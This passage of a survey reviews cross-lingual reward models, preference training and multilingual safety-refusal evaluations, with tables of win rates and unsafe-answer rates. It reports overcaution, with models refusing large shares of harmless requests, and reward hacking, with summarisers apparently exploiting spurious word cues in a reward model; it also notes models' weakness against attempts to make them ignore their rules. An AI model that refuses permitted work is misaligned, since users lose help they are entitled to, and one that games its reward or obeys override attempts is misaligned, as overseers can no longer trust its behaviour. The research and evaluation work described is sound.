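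M-RewardBench largely doesn't measure these differences. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained assistants with 17 different reward models and tested them on cultural tasks. A reward model's accuracy on M-RewardBench explained less than a tenth of the variation in the results, while its accuracy on CARB explained more than 60%. The comparison favors CARB because CARB also tests cultural knowledge, and M-RewardBench may predict other abilities better.

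Training can improve a reward model's cultural judgement. The researchers retrained an existing 7-billion-parameter generative judge on preference data that included HelpSteer3-Preference and their own examples about culture. Its accuracy on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB rose from 54.6% to 75.5%, though some of this gain may come from training examples that resemble the test. On the same languages in M-RewardBench, which is translated, accuracy rose only from 77.8% to 79.2%, so a developer using that benchmark alone would have concluded that the new data made almost no difference.

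## Aligning a model in one language with a reward model from another

A reward model's accuracy on ranked pairs is only an indirect sign of whether it can improve an assistant. A developer can use the reward model's scores to choose among the assistant's answers or to train the assistant itself. Several groups have tried both with a reward model trained on judgements in a different language from the assistant's answers.

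### Choosing an answer or changing the model

Best-of-n uses a reward model without changing the assistant. The assistant writes n responses to a request, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Suppose a Spanish speaker asks for a summary of an article, the assistant writes four, and an English-trained reward model scores them −0.3, 0.8, 0.1 and −1.2. The user gets the second summary. If Spanish readers would grade the four summaries 2, 4, 5 and 1, the user misses the best one but still gets a 4, which is better than the average of 3 they could expect from a single attempt. A reward model can therefore misjudge many pairs of responses and still help. The drawback is that the assistant has to write n times as much for every request.

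Reinforcement learning does the extra work in advance, by training the assistant to write high-scoring responses on the first attempt. It looks for the model whose responses have the highest average value of:

r(x, y) − β (log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x))

Here r(x, y) is again the reward model's score, π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the original instruction-tuned model gives to it. The average of the part in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the original, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. If the new model is 20 times as likely as the original to give a response, the difference in logarithms is about 3. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.3, which reduces a score of 1.2 to 0.9.

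A penalty of this kind kept InstructGPT close to its original version. Best-of-n has no such penalty, but it can exploit a reward model's errors only by choosing among n responses from the original model. DPO, which Hong and colleagues used, optimizes the same objective but learns from existing preference pairs.

### Summaries in six languages

In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) tested aligning models in one language with reward models from another on two tasks. For summarisation, they used mT5-XL (3.7 billion parameters) and a dataset of summaries that people had rated good or bad, in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. They tuned a summariser and trained a reward model in each language, then used every reward model to improve every summariser. For open-ended dialogue, they used PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model, and OpenAssistant conversations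 in English, Spanish and Russian.

They set n to 64 and β to 0.1. Reinforcement learning helped little on the dialogue task, as the creators of OpenAssistant had also found, so the researchers focused on best-of-64 for that task. In every test, a judge compared the improved model's responses with those of the instruction-tuned model in the same language, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. The judges were GPT-4, PaLM-2-L and, for some language pairs, people.

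The table gives win rates (%) for best-of-64 summaries. It compares the English reward model with one trained on ratings in the language of the summaries ("native") and one trained on a machine translation of the English data.

| Language of the summaries | English, PaLM-2-L | Native, PaLM-2-L | Translated English, PaLM-2-L | English, GPT-4 | Native, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 56.4 | 52.3 | 47.9 | 52.6 | 49.0 |
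| Spanish | 66.1 | 62.4 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 59.8 |
| Russian | 70.7 | 63.6 | 64.9 | 70.2 | 63.0 |
| Turkish | 67.2 | 60.4 | 64.5 | 67.0 | 66.6 |
| Vietnamese | 63.1 | 58.0 | 53.1 | 62.1 | 56.5 |

The English reward model improved the summaries in all five languages and beat the native reward model each time, although in Turkish GPT-4's judgments showed almost no difference between the two. Reward models from a different language had an average win rate of 58.8% across all 30 language pairs, compared with 57.5% for reward models trained on translated data.

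Nearly all of that small advantage comes from pairs with English as the source, where the average is 64.7% for the original data and 58.7% for the translations. In the other 25 pairs, the averages differ by less than half a point. The result doesn't show that translating preference data is generally harmful, but it is still useful because most developers have English data and one English reward model can serve many languages.

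The Russian and Vietnamese reward models made both German and English summaries slightly worse under best-of-64, as judged by PaLM-2-L. Under reinforcement learning, however, GPT-4 rated the Vietnamese reward model the best source for five of the six languages. That model's accuracy on Vietnamese ratings was 71.3%, only a little above the 67.9% achieved by always guessing the more common rating.

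A reward model's accuracy generally predicted poorly how much it would help. The ranking of source languages by accuracy correlated at only 0.1 with their ranking by win rate. Wu and colleagues also found no reliable link between how much a reward model helped and language similarity or the amount of each language in mT5's pretraining data. A developer who wants to know whether a reward model will help in Turkish therefore has to test it in Turkish.

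Reinforcement learning hardly changed the Russian summariser. Its KL divergence from the original was at most 0.15, while the Vietnamese summariser's ranged from 1.26 to 4.37. The Russian summariser's GPT-4 win rates were only 50.0% to 52.5%, whichever reward model was used. Because training changed it so little, these win rates are weak evidence of how well reward models judge Russian.

### What human readers preferred

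People who described themselves as native or advanced speakers judged the English and Spanish results. They compared 100 pairs of responses for each best-of-64 combination and 250 for each reinforcement learning combination.

Reinforcement learning improved the summaries for all 12 combinations of reward model and summariser, with win rates in human evaluation between 58.7% and 66.2%. Spanish summaries had a win rate of 65.9% with the English reward model and 62.7% with the Spanish one.

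The Spanish reward model achieved the highest human win rate, 71.4%, on English dialogue, compared with 67.6% for the English reward model. Developers more often need transfer in the opposite direction, from English. On Spanish dialogue, the English reward model achieved only 52.0%, compared with 56.4% for the Spanish one. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error is roughly ten points either way, so 52.0% is compatible with no improvement.

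The model judges rated the same Spanish dialogue more favourably, with 58.0% from GPT-4 and 65.0% from PaLM-2-L. Wu and colleagues defend these judges by showing that they agreed with people about as often as people agree with one another, roughly two times in three. A judge with that level of agreement could still consistently favour one system. The human evidence for English reward models is therefore good for Spanish summaries and weak for Spanish dialogue.

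### Why a foreign reward model might beat a native one

PaLM-2-L preferred the Turkish summaries produced using four of the five reward models from other languages to those produced using the Turkish reward model. This is surprising, because a reward model trained on Turkish ratings should be better at judging Turkish summaries.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the Turkish reward model may also have learned more misleading cues. If the summaries that people rated highly often happened to contain a certain Turkish word, the model may reward that word, and a Turkish summariser can raise its score just by using it more often. An English reward model may overvalue certain English words in the same way, but a Turkish summariser hardly ever writes them, so it has less chance to exploit the error.

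The researchers tested this by predicting reward scores only from how many times each word appeared. These counts explained 0.65 of the variation in scores when a reward model scored its own language and 0.63 when it scored another. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is tiny and the paper gives no margin of error. Word counts can also predict scores for good reasons, since accurate summaries may use different words from inaccurate ones. The 0.63 figure also means that reward models from another language still follow word patterns closely, which may leave a summariser nearly as much to exploit.

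Native reward models did better when the researchers used those same models as judges than when they used GPT-4 or PaLM-2-L. This could be because native reward models overrate certain words. But best-of-64 would produce the same result without that bias, because it selects the response that the native reward model scores highest, and no other choice from the same 64 can get a higher score from that model.

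The researchers also cite the weaker results from translated training data. A reward model trained on Turkish translations has learned Turkish words, so a Turkish summariser could exploit it too. But the researchers acknowledge that translation errors could also explain the lower win rate. If exploitation were the main cause, the gap should also appear when the source language is German or Spanish, yet it almost disappears for those languages.

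The English reward model may have had the simpler advantage of more training data, with 14,031 rated summaries compared with about 7,700 to 8,700 for the others. The authors also mention the quality of English annotation. Neither point explains why the German reward model beat the Turkish one on Turkish summaries after training on a similar amount of data. It remains plausible but unproven that summarisers exploit the quirks of a native reward model. A more direct test would be to check whether summarisers trained against a native reward model overuse the words it scores highly.

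### Without native demonstrations

Wu and colleagues call this transfer zero-shot because it uses no preference data in the target language. But they had already trained their summarisers on demonstrations in that language, ranging from about 30,000 articles with summaries in Turkish to about 429,000 in English. For Turkish, the English reward model only had to help the summariser choose among summaries it could already generate.

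To test alignment without these demonstrations, the researchers machine-translated the source-language demonstrations and tuned new summarisers on the translations. They compared these with the summarisers tuned on native demonstrations. With English as the source and best-of-64, the new summarisers' win rates fell below 50% in all five languages, to 47.1% in Turkish and 14.4% in German, so choosing the best of 64 attempts did not make up for weaker instruction tuning.

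Differences in style seem to have caused more of this loss than translation errors did. The demonstrations came from different collections in different languages, and summaries of news reports differ in style from summaries of how-to articles. When the researchers translated native demonstrations into the source language and back, which adds translation errors but keeps the style, most of the loss disappeared. When they used only how-to articles in every language, the translated demonstrations worked slightly better than native ones in Vietnamese (67.6% against 66.4%) and clearly better in Russian (60.3% against 53.7%).

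Reinforcement learning also depended less on the original demonstrations, probably because it can change how the model writes. Summarisers tuned on translated English demonstrations and then trained against the English reward model reached win rates of 51.9% to 59.6% in four languages, but only 28.8% in German, where training broke down. The authors blame this on settings they had not adjusted for each language pair.

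Even these summarisers were tuned on Turkish or Russian text, although it was machine-generated. The experiments therefore don't show how an English reward model would affect an assistant whose instruction tuning was entirely in English.

### Preference training in one language or several

The experiments above depend on the reward model's judgement carrying over to a new language. An assistant trained on preferences about English answers might also write better answers in other languages. Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* with Aya 23 8B, a Cohere model that had pretraining and instruction tuning in 23 languages but no preference training.

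The researchers machine-translated about 50,000 English prompts into the other 22 languages. For each prompt, Command R+, a multilingual model, wrote a response in the prompt's language. Command, a mainly English model, wrote one in English, which the researchers then translated. A Cohere reward model ranked the translated response lower 91% of the time.

The researchers then trained Aya separately on three sets of 50,000 prompts: one in English alone, one in five languages (English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese), and one in all 23 languages. They also tried 230,000 prompts in all 23. GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained models' answers with the original Aya's. In languages absent from preference training, the win rate was 46.3% after English-only training and up to 54.9% after training in five languages.

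A model with a win rate of 46.3% can still win more often than it loses, because GPT-4 Turbo could declare a tie. When GPT-4 Turbo compared the original Aya with another assistant, Gemma 1.1, Aya won 62.1% of the time, lost 29.4% and tied 8.5%. With the same share of ties, 46.3% wins would mean about 45% losses. Dang and colleagues report that English-only training improved the other languages, but on that assumption the gain would be very small.

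The five-language result is more impressive because the total number of prompts stayed the same. As in instruction tuning, adding a few languages helped others outside the training data. Part of the gain may come from learning to avoid the awkward style of translated text. Training on English pairs could not have this effect because neither response was a translation, whereas in most pairs in the other languages, the worse response was translated.

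Dang and colleagues also compared DPO with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), a form of reinforcement learning. In their experiments, Aya wrote two new responses to each prompt, the reward model scored both, and RLOO made the higher-scoring one more probable and the other less so. DPO instead learned only from responses that Command and Command R+ had written. RLOO beat DPO by up to 10.6 points on average over all 23 languages (54.4% against 43.8%) and by up to 8.3 points in languages absent from preference training.

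### Learning from the model's own answers

*CROCO*, by Zhang and colleagues, applies DPO to the assistant's own responses. The researchers translated 20,000 English instructions into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Two multilingual assistants, EuroLLM-9B and the 3-billion-parameter Tiny Aya, each wrote 64 responses to every instruction in every language. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model trained in English, scored the responses.

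For each instruction, the researchers used the highest-scoring response as the better one in the pair, and the response scoring closest to two standard deviations below the average as the worse one. Earlier work in English had found that this works better than always using the lowest-scoring response as the worse one. The two responses differ clearly in quality, but both are usually recognisable attempts at the task.

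DPO on these pairs made little difference to scores on tests with mostly fixed answers, such as reading comprehension and general knowledge. EuroLLM's average score in each language changed by between −1.3 and +3.6 points, and rose in 10 of 14 comparisons (seven languages, each with single-language and multilingual training). The paper claims gains for Tiny Aya in 11 of 14, but its table of results shows seven, and no change exceeds 0.6 points. DPO's main benefit was avoiding the damage done by ordinary instruction tuning on the translated data, which lowered scores in almost every case, by as much as 11.3 points in Italian.

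Open-ended answers improved more. One judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, preferred the trained EuroLLM to the original in all seven languages, with win rates from 53.8% in Danish to 58.4% in Dutch. For Tiny Aya the range was 55.5% to 66.3%. These win rates correct for the judge's preference for longer answers. EuroLLM also improved in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh when trained on each language separately.

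The results were less favorable with a second judge, Magistral Small. EuroLLM's win rates were between 51.1% and 56.9%, and the original Tiny Aya did better in Danish and English. Magistral was also less accurate than Qwen on M-RewardBench, so its judgments may be less reliable. But the Qwen judge and the Skywork reward model both come from the Qwen family and may share some preferences. No humans evaluated the answers.

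Zhang and colleagues also trained EuroLLM on English preference pairs alone. Pairs in the target language produced larger average gains across the six other languages, but only because of Italian, where they raised the score by 3.6 points while the English pairs lowered it by 0.7. Without Italian, the English pairs did slightly better. This is some evidence that English preference training is enough for an assistant that already works in the other languages, at least on tests with fixed answers.

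Both this study and Dang's suggest that an assistant learns more from its own responses than from another model's. When Zhang and colleagues trained EuroLLM on Tiny Aya's responses, most of the gains shrank or disappeared. The two studies disagree about scoring new responses during training. Dang and colleagues got their best results this way, but it did not help EuroLLM in a small Danish test. Zhang and colleagues argue that continued training against an external reward model amplifies the reward model's biases, but Dang and colleagues also used an external reward model. The Danish test is weak evidence against the approach because it used 16 responses per prompt instead of 64.

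A developer can also score responses without a separate reward model. After DPO, the logarithm of the ratio between an assistant's new and old probabilities for a response can serve as a score, because it shows how strongly training favoured that response. In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, Yang, Wu and colleagues use such scores from an English-trained assistant to label responses in other languages for further training.

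### Ranking English and translated answers together

Scores that only compare responses within one language do not teach an assistant that a Korean question should get a Korean answer. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, address this with cross-lingual ranking preference optimization (CRPO). Each training example has a prompt in the target language and four responses, which the method ranks in this order:

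1. the better response in the target language
2. the better response in English
3. the worse response in the target language
4. the worse response in English

The loss applies the Bradley–Terry formula to all six pairs of the four responses, weighting some pairs more than others. Each response's score is the probability ratio described above. A further term directly raises the probability of the top-ranked response. The ranking places a good English answer above a bad Korean one, which is debatable for users who can't read English.

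The researchers used a GPT-5 model to translate 3,000 English preference pairs into each of five languages and kept the English judgements, so training needs no reward model. The same GPT-5 model then compared the trained models' answers with those of an instruction-tuned model. The table gives length-adjusted win rates, in per cent, for CRPO and for ordinary DPO on the same English and translated pairs.

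| Base model | Method | Chinese | Indonesian | Korean | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | DPO | 57.8 | 57.9 | 54.3 | 38.6 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | CRPO | 64.2 | 63.8 | 63.0 | 44.1 | 37.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 60.2 | 59.2 | 65.0 | 46.2 | 34.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | CRPO | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.5 | 61.8 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 55.7 | 56.0 | 51.5 | 28.0 | 24.6 |
| Mistral 7B | CRPO | 62.8 | 66.8 | 62.9 | 50.8 | 48.7 |

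CRPO beat DPO in every column. In Swahili and Bengali, however, DPO made all three models worse than they were after instruction tuning, and CRPO clearly improved only Llama 3.

Some of CRPO's advantage probably comes from teaching the model to reply in the right language, since the judge gives lower scores to answers in the wrong one. When Lee and colleagues gave all pairs equal weight, win rates dropped, which they attribute mainly to the model answering in English again. Using one model as both translator and judge may also favour assistants that imitate its style.

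*CAPO* (Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal, 2025) describes another problem with applying DPO to several languages at once. The same sentence breaks into more tokens in some languages than in others, which changes the size of the probability differences that DPO learns from. Models trained with the paper's adjusted loss identified the better of two translations more often than models trained with DPO in seven of eight languages, with English the exception. So even a reward model that ranks responses correctly within each language may not be enough to balance training between languages.

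### Rewards from checkable answers

Much recent reinforcement learning uses a program to check answers instead of relying on judgements of quality. For a mathematics problem or logic puzzle, the program can give a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The check works equally well in Bengali and English, so only the skill that the model learns has to transfer between languages, not the reward.

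Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, ran a large study of this kind with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and GRPO makes those scoring above the group's average more probable and those scoring below it less probable. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25 (the standard version also rescales these values). If all eight are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the correctness reward. The researchers therefore made a type of puzzle harder once the model solved more than 70% of recent attempts.

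They trained nine models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and SmolLM3 families, with up to 8 billion parameters, on 62 types of puzzle. They trained each model separately on puzzles in each of 11 languages, and once more on a mix of all 11. The table shows the improvement in accuracy, in percentage points, on new puzzles of the same types, averaged over the nine models.

| Test language | Trained in that language | Trained in English | Trained in the best other language |
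|---|---|---|---|
| French | 25.6 | 21.8 | 24.6 (Spanish) |
| Chinese | 27.5 | 20.5 | 22.6 (Russian) |
| Japanese | 26.8 | 21.5 | 24.6 (Chinese) |
| Bengali | 30.7 | 22.7 | 25.6 (Telugu) |
| Telugu | 31.2 | 18.9 | 23.1 (Bengali) |
| Swahili | 32.2 | 17.3 | 20.5 (Telugu) |

English training transferred to every language, but it was not the best foreign source for any of the other ten languages, and it was the worst for Swahili. Training in the test language itself worked best, and its advantage was largest in Telugu and Swahili, which gained least from training in other languages.

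In all the runs behind these figures, however, the model also earned a bonus when it answered correctly and reasoned in English. "Trained in Bengali" therefore means that the problems were in Bengali but the reasoning was mostly in English. When the researchers instead rewarded reasoning in the language of the problem, accuracy was 1.3 to 4.1 points lower on average, depending on the model. English may therefore be a good language for reasoning even if it is a mediocre one for the training problems.

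Some models that had already been instruction-tuned lost much of their ability on difficult mathematics that was not part of training, a decline that the puzzle results did not show. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by an average of 15.7 points in the language of its training problems and 20.7 points in other languages. Training on English problems mostly prevented such losses, while mixing all 11 languages was less effective.

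The study ran each configuration once, with the same settings for every language, so small differences between source languages may be due to chance. The researchers also left out the KL penalty, following other recent work on reasoning. They note that the penalty might have reduced the losses in mathematics but could also have limited the gains on the puzzles.

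## Refusals in languages that safety training hardly covered

Developers also use instruction tuning and preference training to teach assistants to decline some requests, such as requests for help with a violent crime. In the instruction-tuning examples, the right response is a refusal, and in the preference pairs, the refusal is the better response. Most of this data is in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were entirely in English.

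The experiments on helpfulness don't show whether refusals learned from such data carry over to Slovenian or Swahili, because OpenAI had not trained InstructGPT to refuse, and Chirkova and Nikoulina's harmlessness scores came from everyday requests. Refusals also have to be more reliable than helpful answers. An assistant is useful if it answers 85% of Korean questions well, but one that declines 85% of harmful Korean requests still helps with the rest, and a person who wants harmful help can choose which language to ask in.

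### What a fair test needs

A fair test uses the same requests in every language, with translations checked by speakers of each language. A mistranslated request may no longer be harmful, so a model can pass or fail for the wrong reason. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) used Google Translate to put harmful requests into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, then had native speakers correct the results. Even a correctly translated request can fail to be a valid test. In a Cantonese study by Canada's AI safety institute, annotators applying Canadian law no longer considered some requests malicious.

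Replies to harmful requests need at least three categories, because a model that can't write a language well may neither refuse nor help. For example, a model might refuse 95 of 100 harmful requests in English and answer five, but in a low-resource language refuse 60, answer five and produce gibberish for 35. The rate of harmful answers is 5% in both languages, but nobody knows how the model would respond to those 35 requests if it could write the language better. *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, counts incoherent and off-target replies separately for this reason. Its lower-resource languages looked clearly worse only when the researchers added these replies to the harmful ones.

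The test also needs harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Results on harmless requests also help explain a low refusal rate. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) measured both kinds and found that models often answered harmful requests in low-resource languages while still answering harmless ones. If the models had been generally unable to follow instructions in those languages, they would have struggled with the harmless requests too.

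Finally, part of an apparent safety gap can come from an automatic evaluator that can't process the replies properly. *AfriGuard* (2026) compared two evaluators on ten African languages. The baseline evaluator, which had no specific training in these languages and could process only 512 tokens, gave low refusal rates for unsafe requests in most of them. The project's own evaluator gave higher rates.

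### A joint test by government institutes

An international network of government AI safety institutes has published three joint tests, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). The second, from February 2025, included a comparison of languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes that comparison. Singapore's institute led the work, with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK.

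The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The 699 English prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to make a model ignore its rules, with some harmless prompts mixed in. Native speakers checked the translations, though some languages, including Cantonese, had only part of the set. A third model judged the replies, then annotators at the institutes judged them too, and the annotators' verdicts took precedence. During the work, the institutes added a "not applicable" label for replies that fitted neither verdict.

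The main result is an acceptability rate, the share of replies that were both safe and relevant. It differs from a refusal rate because a good answer to a harmless prompt also counts as acceptable. The two models averaged 85.1% and 73.7%, but the report does not show which model got which score. Other languages, including well-covered ones such as Mandarin and Japanese, generally scored slightly below English, but all were within about 10–15% of it.

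The gap varied with the type of request. Both models were weakest against attempts to make them ignore their rules. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable replies to only about half of these attempts. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in some other languages, with English about 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 for the other. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points in a single category, so the safety of replies depends on the model as well as the language.

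The automatic judge would have been a poor substitute for the annotators. It disagreed with them on 18.9% of Japanese replies, 15.0% of Telugu replies and 10.6% of Mandarin replies. These rates are about as large as the gap between languages that the test was meant to measure. The most common disagreement was over replies that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. In one example, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked about running a DNA test on it. The model explained what the test would require and recommended consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the reply because of the warning, while the annotator considered it encouragement.

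The wording of refusals also varies by language. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid a direct no, which would be impolite. Some Cantonese replies described legal alternatives without declining. A program that searches for phrases such as "I cannot help" would miss these refusals.

Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative because they rest on one run per language and few annotators. One of the two models officially supports many of the tested languages, and the other supports only English. The results are anonymous, so readers cannot compare the two models on this point. Official support also does not show which languages the developer used in safety training. The test therefore measures how consistently finished models refuse across languages, but it cannot attribute those refusals to English data. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across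 Domains* (2026) reports that the institutes used two judge models instead of one in a later joint test of AI agents.

### Developers' figures and released models

Developers report on the safety of their own models in system cards. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card*, from August 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of single harmful requests, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. Anthropic says the newer Opus 5 responds harmlessly at high rates and has one of the lowest rates of refusing harmless requests among recent models.

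Overall rates like these can hide poor performance in one language. If a test covered seven languages equally, a model could score 99.9% in six of them and 92% in the seventh and still average 98.8%. Even high rates in every language would not establish transfer from English, because the developer may have included those languages in safety training.

In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), an independent study, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of harmful requests across nine configurations that varied the language of parts of the prompt. The study notes that explaining differences between languages would require knowing how much of each language was in a model's pretraining and safety training data.

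Open models are a little more informative. According to Baiamonte and colleagues, Apertus was tuned on multilingual data and OLMo wasn't. A refusal in German from an Apertus model is therefore no evidence of English-only transfer, while one from an OLMo model comes closer to a real test. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested both, along with other open models.

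They used two sets of harmful English requests, HarmBench (200 requests, extended to 60 languages) and WildGuard (500 requests, extended to 44). For each request, they also made harmless versions with nearly the same wording. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, in the original English and in translation, and the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused.

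| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | HarmBench, harmless refused | WildGuard, English | WildGuard, translated | WildGuard, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 10.7 | 6.1 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 14.2 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 7.5 |
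| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 17.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 45.1 |

Olmo gave no unsafe answers to the HarmBench requests in English, but it answered 13.7% of them unsafely when they were translated. A developer who tested only in English would have missed this. Olmo still avoided unsafe answers to most of the translated requests, so a good deal of its safety training seems to have carried over.

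Translation may not explain the whole gap, because the English column uses the original requests, whereas the translated ones also contain new wording and details. On WildGuard, paraphrasing alone raised the rate of unsafe answers for all seven models tested, by up to 3.7 points. Because the score counts unsafe answers rather than refusals, an incoherent reply can also count as safe.

Apertus 70B did no better than Olmo on translated requests despite its multilingual tuning, so including other languages in tuning does not guarantee reliable refusals in them. Llama 3.3 gave unsafe answers more often to English requests than to translated ones. Qwen3.5 did well almost everywhere on harmful requests, but its results are weak evidence for transfer from English because its predecessor, Qwen2.5, already had multilingual instruction tuning.

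### Refusals taught in English alone

Krasnodębska and colleagues compared English-only and multilingual refusal training in a controlled experiment. They built a dataset in 12 European languages, in which every prompt is harmful and comes with a refusal and a harmful answer. They started with 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 that answered most harmful requests. They trained each with DPO to prefer the refusals, once on 2,889 English examples and once on the same number in each of the 12 languages.

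The table shows the share of 1,400 harmful test requests per language that received a harmful answer, in per cent.

| Test language | 8B, before | 8B, English only | 8B, all 12 languages | 70B, before | 70B, English only | 70B, all 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74.7 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 81.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| French | 49.7 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 55.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Polish | 79.0 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 88.9 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
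| Slovak | 62.1 | 3.6 | 9.2 | 72.1 | 13.5 | 0.7 |
| Slovenian | 58.2 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 73.3 | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| Latvian | 53.9 | 6.2 | 8.9 | 57.3 | 7.5 | 1.1 |
| Average of all 12 | 59.4 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 67.9 | 5.1 | 0.5 |

English examples alone removed most of the harmful answers in every language. Krasnodębska and colleagues still conclude that English-only training is insufficient, and the larger model's results support this: after that training, it gave harmful answers to one in five Slovenian requests and more than one in eight Slovak ones. The smaller model's results don't support it, because its average rate of harmful answers was lower after English-only training than after training in all 12 languages, even though the multilingual run had 12 times as many examples. The paper's text describes the balanced data as best for both models, but its table contradicts this.

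It is unclear why the larger model transferred less well. In further runs, the researchers trained the smaller model on one language at a time. English was again the best source overall, and Latvian and Lithuanian were the worst.

The test was also relatively easy. Its requests came from the same process as the training data, with the same 14 categories of harm and ten writing styles, so the models had been trained on similar requests in English. The ordinary release of Llama 3.1 8B, which had not been trained on this dataset, gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the English requests, 33.7% of the Slovenian ones and 34.6% of the Latvian ones. English-only training can therefore transfer well to familiar kinds of request, but these results don't show how well it transfers to unfamiliar ones. The starting models may also have retained some effects of earlier safety training, which would make refusals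 easier to restore than to teach for the first time.

### Languages with little text

The 12 European languages all have substantial written resources compared with most of the world's languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies that include languages with fewer resources, selected from about 1,500 search results. The studies repeatedly found weaker safety in low-resource languages, across several model families and regions. In a 2023 study, for example, GPT-4 answered up to 79% of harmful requests in low-resource languages, compared with less than 15% in high-resource ones. The newer models in Neuwinger's test show that rates this high are not inevitable.

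The most common explanation in the review is limited pretraining text. Several of its studies found that safety training helped mainly in languages the model already handled well. The review does not combine the studies into one estimate, and it includes only work published in English. There is the least evidence on African languages, where the problem may be worst, because they have few benchmarks of their own.

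Many of the tests are translated from English and leave out local dangers. One study in the review found that GPT-OSS-20B, when prompted in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. The same model gave almost no unsafe answers to the translated requests in Neuwinger's test. Training a model to refuse more often would not prevent this kind of error, because it can only decline to recommend products that it can identify as poisonous.

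Researchers have also looked inside the models for the source of these failures. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) cites a 2025 finding that well-covered languages largely share an internal signal linked to refusal, but she found the signal weak in Bashkir and Tajik. Oppong and colleagues similarly found that harmful requests in the four African languages they studied produced less than 10% of the English signal in most combinations of model and language. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* adds that a model's internal state can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in languages where it seldom refuses. Some failures may therefore occur because the model recognises a harmful request but doesn't connect this to refusing.

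Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, tried to strengthen this connection. They looked for connected parts of the network that mattered more when a model refused harmful requests than when it answered ordinary ones, and identified the parts that English shared with each of nine other languages. They then trained only these safety-related parts, which contain less than 1% of the model's parameters, using English as the reference language.

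The method cut Gemma 2 9B's average rate of unsafe answers on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages, from 12.3% to 2.3% across five languages, including English. The rate fell from 20.3% to 4.1% in Bengali and from 14.6% to 2.9% in Swahili. Ordinary DPO lowered the average only to 11.5% and slightly raised the Bengali rate. Developers therefore seem able to build on behaviour shared between languages. But finding the shared parts required harmful requests with refusals in every language, so the method still needs data beyond English. GPT-4o judged the replies, so the figures depend on its reliability in Bengali and Swahili.

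### Harmless requests refused

Safety training can also make a model refuse too much. GPT-OSS gave almost no unsafe answers in any language, but it refused 32% of the requests labeled harmless in one of Neuwinger's sets and 45% in the other. Some of these refusals may have been reasonable. When speakers of 11 languages checked samples, they agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. When they rejected a "harmless" label, it was often because the request still seemed harmful to them.

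*TukaBench* likewise found that models often refused close to half of its harmless requests, perhaps because they reacted to dangerous-sounding words rather than the meaning of the whole sentence. English and the African languages differed most clearly in how many replies were incoherent or off-target. A Hausa speaker with a harmless question may therefore notice these replies more than refusals.

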